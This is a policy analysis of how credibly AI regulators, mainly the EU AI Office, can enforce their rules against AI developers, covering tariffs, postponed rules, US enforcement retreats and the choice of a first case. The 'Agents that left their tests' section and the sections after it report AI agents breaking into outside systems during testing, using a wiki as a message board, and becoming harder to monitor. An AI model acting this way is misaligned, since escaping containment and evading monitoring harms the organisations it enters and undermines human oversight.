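A tariff can easily cost Europe more than a fine brings in. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would add roughly €5 billion a year in duties, shared by European exporters and American buyers. The tariff can fall on exporters with no connection to technology, which Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist interviewed by 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, described as opening a second battlefield. Carmakers and wine producers then have a reason to lobby against a fine on an AI developer.

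So far the pressure has not stopped the Commission from fining American companies. In September 2025 the press reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up Google's fine, but the delay lasted only days. The Commission also gave Google 60 days to change its conduct or face further fines, according to 冯. In the reputation models described earlier, a fine that the regulator imposes despite a tariff threat is better evidence of toughness than one it can impose without consequences for itself.

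American pressure may still have reduced the fines. Google's €890 million was about 0.25% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, and the law allows up to 10%. The Commission has other reasons to stay far below that limit, including its duty to keep fines proportionate, so outsiders can't tell how much the tariffs mattered. A developer could reasonably conclude that American pressure won't prevent a fine but may keep it small. If managers in the worked example expect a fine of $300 million instead of $1.5 billion, the expected cost of the violation falls from $140 million to $28 million.

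The protection that US tariff threats give AI companies depends on nationality. The US government has no obvious reason to threaten tariffs over a fine on France's Mistral or China's DeepSeek, so those companies should take the AI Office's enforcement threat more seriously than an American rival of the same size should. The Office might also choose one of them if it wanted an easy first case, but that would do little to convince American developers that it would act against them.

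A regulator's own government can also put pressure on it. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted more investment, replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with a former head of Amazon's UK business. The government later instructed the authority to give more weight to economic growth.

### The postponed rules

The AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered that "there is no stop the clock", but that November the Commission proposed a delay. The amending law of July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

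Firms that ignored the original deadline did better than firms that prepared for it. A company that put off €2 million of compliance work for the extra 16 months saved about €240,000 at a 10% discount rate. Waiting also gave legislators time to soften the rules before the company had spent anything. Managers who noticed this will probably start later next time, and if enough of them are unprepared in late 2027, governments will have another reason to postpone.

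The Commission had a reasonable case for the delay. Firms were supposed to show compliance mainly by following technical standards, which the European standards bodies had not finished. Without the standards, a careful firm could not be sure what it had to do to comply, and courts might well have annulled the first fines. Many countries also had no authority ready to enforce the rules.

The Commission's original proposal tied the new date to the readiness of standards, with a latest possible date. The final law has fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply even if the standards are late again. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises an investigation in which the New York Times blamed worries about competitiveness for slowing the Act and budget limits for hampering its enforcement. Missing standards and worries about competitiveness probably both contributed to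 the delay. But the Commission kept the August 2026 date for its powers over general-purpose models despite pressure to delay, so developers of those models have less reason than other firms to doubt its deadlines.

### Federal attempts to override the states

American developers face similar uncertainty about state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome.

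An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 stayed in force. But a state can lose more federal funding by enforcing its law than it could collect in penalties. California's allocation under the broadband programme was about $1.9 billion, although the order applied only to the money left over after building networks, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. The order also gives developers a reason to spend as little as possible on compliance that a court or Congress might make unnecessary. If managers see a 30% chance each year that either will override the law, they will give it about an even chance of lasting two years.

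### The retreat of American enforcement

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects customers of banks and lenders, retreated furthest from enforcement. Its acting director ordered staff to stop nearly all work in February 2025, and the bureau then dropped many of its lawsuits. It also released firms from existing settlements. In July 2025, for example, it ended a November 2024 order requiring Navy Federal Credit Union to refund customers more than $80 million and pay a $15 million penalty.

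The SEC brought about 30% fewer actions against public companies in the fiscal year to September 2025 than in the year before, by the consultancy Cornerstone Research's count. The FTC reopened its case against the AI writing tool Rytr, which it had accused in 2024 of helping users produce fake reviews, and set aside the resulting order in December 2025. It cited the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI.

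Firms can learn from these reversals that continuing to contest a case can save them money. If a developer sees a 30% chance that a new administration will drop the case against it during a five-year appeal, the chance that the fine survives falls from 60% to 42%, and the expected cost in the worked example falls from $140 million to $98 million. The same fine would deter more if the regulator could finish the case within one term of office.

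Firms' behavior since 2025 is hard to measure well, partly because misconduct usually comes to light years later and a less active regulator finds less of it. The reported jump in bans on messaging apps after the SEC ended its campaign is only weak evidence that firms stayed cautious.

The FBI's earlier retreat from white-collar crime enforcement gives better evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it moved agents to counterterrorism, and some field offices moved many more than others. In *The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement* (2021), Trung Nguyen compared the areas these offices covered. Offices that moved more agents referred fewer white-collar cases for prosecution, and wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud inside financial institutions then increased more in their areas. To avoid confusing cause and effect, Nguyen predicted each office's shift from the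 size of the local Muslim population, which influenced where the FBI sent its agents but had no obvious connection with fraud.

Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson found a similar effect for pollution. In March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would relax enforcement during the pandemic. Air pollution then rose in counties with many industrial sites compared with counties that had few. The pandemic changed many other things in the same weeks, so this evidence is weaker than Nguyen's. In both cases enforcement changed while the law stayed the same. Neither case is much evidence about a regulator that firms have never feared, because relaxing enforcement can remove deterrence only where it existed.

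### Reasons to hold back

A young regulator can also make its threat less credible by bringing a case too soon. Suppose the AI Office has two teams and commits one to a safety-test case that it has a 40% chance of winning. If it loses after five years, it will have tied up half its capacity for that time and shown developers a defense that works. If it first spends a year hiring testers and writing to developers about what it expects, it might raise the chance to 70%. The delay is worthwhile if violations during that year do limited harm.

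Developers can't easily distinguish a regulator that is preparing to enforce from one that has given up. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement of the EU's AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted. He complained only weeks after the powers took effect, which was early to judge. The AI Office could make developers more likely to believe it is preparing by publishing what it expects of them and when it will start enforcing those expectations, because breaking a public promise would embarrass it.

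### Protecting the regulator

**Fees on industry** would free the AI Office from yearly budget disputes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded entirely by such fees and spends more than £700 million a year. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges large platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide yearly profit for supervision. That formula would work badly for AI because a developer that loses money would pay nothing. Firms can also challenge fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act.

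Protected funding is not enough to keep a regulator working. The CFPB draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't use the annual budget to cut its funding. Its own acting director halted its work anyway, and in July 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

**Fixed terms** are meant to protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal. EU law requires data protection authorities to be completely independent and gives their members terms of at least four years. The head of the AI Office is a Commission official and has no such protection. Fixed terms also protect leaders only if courts enforce them. In March 2025, Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners of the FTC before their terms ended, despite a 1935 Supreme Court precedent. The Court let one of the dismissals stand while it considered the case.

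Another option is a separate agency like the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises credit rating agencies, charges them fees and fines them without a vote of the commissioners. The law lists each violation with a range of fines, which leaves ESMA little discretion and so gives politicians less to bargain over. Such a list would be harder to write for AI safety tests, which change with every generation of models.

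Private lawsuits can continue when a regulator loses interest. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules let people injured by defective software sue its maker without proving fault. The rules cover harm such as injury and property damage, so people can't use them to sue a firm for skipping a test until harm occurs. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Lawsuits may also be a poor substitute for a well-staffed regulator. Howell Jackson and Mark Roe compared countries in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009) and found that the regulator's budget and staff predicted the size of financial markets better than the rules on private liability did. Richer markets can also afford larger regulators, so causation may run both ways.

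**Several enforcers** make it harder for one government to remove the threat of enforcement. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Capital One, accusing it of depriving savers of more than $2 billion in interest, but dropped the case six weeks later. The change of government did not end the bank's legal exposure. New York's Attorney General sued over the same accounts in May. The bank also offered $425 million to settle a lawsuit by customers, and a judge rejected the first version of that deal as inadequate. A federal override of state AI laws would remove this kind of backup.

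European privacy law has another kind of backup, because the European Data Protection Board can instruct a national authority to impose a fine. The Irish authority imposed its largest fine, €1.2 billion on Meta, on the Board's instruction. This arrangement also slows cases and causes disputes over who is in charge, and Italy lost its fine on OpenAI because of one such dispute. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so if it decides that a case would cost too much in tariffs, no other authority can bring the case under the Act.

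## What AI regulators have done with their powers so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal case against any developer of a general-purpose model, but it seemed close to doing so. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only asked the two companies for information and was assessing their replies.

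### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests that same week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. AFP reported on 1 September that the requests had gone to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

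The AI Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

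*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that "more than 30" companies received a request of any kind. According to Euractiv, that figure covers only the copyright questions, and Virkkunen did not say how many companies had to answer the questions about safety. The difference matters to a developer estimating its risk, because a demand for a missing summary reveals little about how closely the AI Office examines safety tests.

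### Agents that left their tests

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2026, three of the largest AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems during tests.

| Developer | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents attacked RubyGems in May | Researchers published it on 11 September |
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
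| OpenAI | Agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Anthropic | A Claude model gained access to three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed it in the summer |
| Google | A Gemini model entered three companies' systems | Google disclosed it on 18 September |

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it publicly. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission admitted that OpenAI had filed no report about RubyGems.

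On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen believes this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. A recall would do little here, since it removes a model from the market and these incidents happened during testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also answer that it has already shut the model down and now uses another.

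The EU has some independent information about the latest models. By 10 September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing looks like voluntary cooperation, not a formal evaluation under Article 92.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article of 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

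In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen said that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. She did not name any company, and the topics were the same as in August, so the speech alone does not show that the Office had sent separate questions about the incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, is the firmest evidence that it had, and it names both companies. They had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. The Act's scientific panel contributed questions.

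According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission's November questions were a request for additional information and also covered reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Stuart Russell and the other signatories of the open letter to EU leaders want the EU to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, has also written that requests are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

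### What a "simple" request can compel

The August requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, the Commission cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request, but it can fine one for giving a false or misleading answer. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one and can fine the company if it ignores that too.

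The text of Article 101 is stricter than the competition rules. It lists failure to comply with a request as an offence and does not mention a second request. A developer that relies on the competition rules and stays silent therefore risks a fine, even if the Commission would probably write again first.

Competition law also limits what the Commission can ask. A company has to provide facts and existing documents, but the Commission can't make it admit that it broke the law. If judges apply the same limit to the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer how many times its models escaped, but not whether its safeguards were illegally weak.

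Even so, an incomplete answer to a factual question can be easier for the Commission to prove than inadequate safety testing. Suppose a developer lists four escapes and an employee later reveals a fifth. The Commission could show that the answer was incomplete by comparing it with the developer's own records. It would still have to establish intent or negligence, but it would not have to decide how much safety testing the Act requires. Nobody has publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of answering falsely.

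### Signatories of the Code of Practice

The August requests seem to fit the Commission's plan to send more requests to developers that have not signed the Code of Practice. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months, and Cornelißen reports that most of the requests went to companies outside the informal talks. But taking part in talks is not the same as signing the Code, so this is only rough evidence of how the Commission treats signatories.

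OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, but both received formal questions after the AI Office found their voluntary answers inadequate. Signatories can evidently lose the lighter treatment.

Signing the Code may also make a violation easier to prove. Pandit suggests checking whether signatories have kept their commitments to reassess their risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but it would help the Commission prove negligence. A company that has not signed has to show that it complies in some other way, which takes more work but leaves more room for argument.

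### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments.

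The Commission has put forward two different readings of when the duties on systemic risk apply. It told Soares that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The best support for this is Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A duty to control the risks of development would mean little if it began only at release.

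An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official's reading fits the facts of the case, but the Act's text gives it little clear support, because the exemption depends on whether the model has been released and does not mention escapes. The exemption does exclude tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned trials of a system, and an accidental escape hardly resembles one.

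Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He thinks the difficulty is that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing a product on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs, but he too said the power to restrict or recall applies to models already on the EU market.

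Fines would deter careless developers much less under the narrower of the two official readings. Under the lifecycle reading, the Commission could fine a developer for weak containment even if nothing escaped. Under the narrower reading, it could do so only after an escape that affected the EU. Suppose one careless developer in 20 has such an escape, and the AI Office always finds out. The chance of detection in the worked example would then drop from 50% to 5%, and the expected fine would fall from $140 million to $14 million.

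OpenAI could also object that its agents entered RubyGems and Hugging Face before 2 August 2026, the date the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties had applied since August 2025, but EU law generally forbids applying a penalty to conduct that ended before the penalty existed. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that the developer never corrected. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

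If judges limit the Act to released models, developers can avoid it for longer by keeping their most capable models in-house. A judgment for the Commission would apply to every developer, so even a small fine could justify years of litigation. Until a court rules, a developer's lawyers can argue in good faith that the law is uncertain, which also makes negligence harder to prove.

### What happened under the Digital Services Act

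The Commission has faced this situation before with the Digital Services Act, whose first duties applied to the largest platforms from late August 2023.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First duties | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2025 |
| First formal request for information | 12 October 2023, to X | 24 August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | 18 December 2023, against X | Possibly December 2026 or January 2027 |
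| First fine | 5 December 2025, €120 million on X | None yet |

The Commission fined X almost two years after opening proceedings. If it opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and works at the same speed, it will reach a decision around the end of 2028. By then, the company will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

Some platforms changed their products long before anyone paid a fine. In March 2024 the European Commission asked LinkedIn whether advertisers could use users' LinkedIn groups to target them by sensitive traits such as political opinions. In June LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU use group membership at all. TikTok had launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself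 two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

The TikTok and LinkedIn cases are better evidence than Christoph's general claim that platforms "recalibrated", because the timing makes it likely that the Commission's action caused the change. But neither company gave up much. TikTok's rewards were new and available in two countries, and LinkedIn kept most of its advertising tools. X, by contrast, contested the Commission's case over its paid blue checkmarks, which were a main selling point of its subscriptions. A request for information may therefore be enough to make an AI developer publish a missing summary, but the developer would probably contest a demand to delay a release.

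The fine on X does not seem to have made the company much more cautious. Less than two months later, in January 2026, the Commission opened another investigation of X after its Grok tool produced manipulated sexual images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The new investigation concerns a different kind of alleged failure, so it provides little evidence about whether the fine deterred X from repeating the earlier one.

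### California, New York and federal investigators

The first prominent allegation under California's SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated as high risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's own published framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that the company had followed the law.

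SB 53 holds developers to frameworks they write themselves, so a developer can use an ambiguous sentence in its framework as a defence. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, other developers would have a reason to write more ambiguous frameworks.

Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties under SB 53, and he does not appear to have sued any developer under it as of early December 2026. His office may be investigating in private, or it may have decided that a penalty of at most $1 million per violation does not justify a long case against a company with far more lawyers.

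Bonta acted much faster over Grok. In January 2026 he opened an investigation of its developer, xAI, and within days sent a letter demanding that the company stop producing sexual images of people without their consent. That case relied on other laws, and the state did not have to interpret a safety framework to find a violation because the victims were easy to identify and anyone could see the images.

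A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. If the case survives, the non-profit could obtain internal documents that no regulator has published, and these could show other developers what happened.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. A person familiar with the investigation told Axios that on 14 October, the day of Virkkunen's speech in Dublin, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents. These demands resemble subpoenas, and the agency can ask a court to enforce them. A developer that answers EU and US regulators about the same incident has to keep its answers consistent,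 which makes it harder to leave something out.

New York still has to prepare its new oversight office before the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can reuse much of the paperwork they produced for California, but they will need to report incidents faster, because California normally allows 15 days and New York only 72 hours. Missed deadlines are easy to prove, so they are a likely subject for New York's first cases.

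### South Korea's grace period

South Korea has been the most lenient. Its grace period rules out fines until at least late January 2027, and the science ministry could extend it. The ministry also said it would investigate companies during that period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

A grace period suits firms that want to comply but do not yet know how, and many Korean start-ups said they were in that position. Every firm also knows how long it can wait to comply. Dropping most investigations may matter more than delaying fines, because the maximum fine is small and the ministry learns less about what the companies are doing.

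The EU's year without enforcement powers was similar, except that the AI Office spent it in technical talks with developers. Mätzler describes the Office's approach then as very cooperative and believes the Office now expects developers to have used the time to prepare. That expectation is reasonable for companies that took part in the talks, but some companies that received letters in August had not taken part.

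### Which case to bring first

The AI Office could start with a developer that has published no summary of its training data and has probably already ignored a letter about it. The Office would probably win, which matters after the annulments in Luxembourg and Rome. Its staff would also learn to handle evidence and deadlines before they faced a more determined opponent.

Developers may conclude that the Office avoids arguments about safety. A developer that could gain $300 million by releasing a month early would then have no more reason than before to run its tests.

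A case about the break-ins would address the more serious harm. It would also settle whether the Act covers testing, which other developers need to know before they decide how much to spend on containment. If the Commission doesn't act on the best-known incidents of 2026, developers may reasonably conclude that it won't act on the next ones either. But the case combines nearly every difficulty: the scope of the Act, the date of the incidents, the proof of negligence and the technical evidence.

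Which case a regulator should bring depends heavily on how much harm a defeat would cause. Suppose a fine for missing summaries has a 90% chance of surviving in court and would prevent €50 million of harm by making other firms comply, while a fine for a safety failure has a 40% chance and would prevent €500 million. The expected benefits are €45 million and €200 million, so the safety fine is the better choice unless losing it would encourage other developers to take risks that cause more than about €258 million of harm.

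The Commission investigated X on easier and harder charges together and decided the easier ones first. It fined X €120 million for misleading checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers data. The harder charges, about illegal content and manipulation, were still open at the time. Deciding the easier charges first produced a result, but it left the most important part of the case unresolved for more than two years.

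An undisclosed incident would make a better first case than a missing summary, because it is fairly easy to prove and still concerns safety. OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems attack is a possible first case, with the same problems as a case about the break-ins. If the Act does not cover testing, OpenAI may have had no duty to report, and the attack took place in May, before the powers took effect. A case about a false or incomplete answer to the autumn's questions would avoid most of these problems, because the developer would have given the answer after the powers took effect and in reply to a direct question. A fine for such an answer would also protect the information the Commission needs for every later safety case.

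The Commission can bring that case only if a developer gives it grounds to. If OpenAI and Anthropic answered fully, the Commission has their own account of what went wrong and must decide whether to test its reading of the Act in court. It could open the safety investigation now and set a public date for deciding it, so that a quick fine for a developer's missing summary would not look like a substitute for the investigation.
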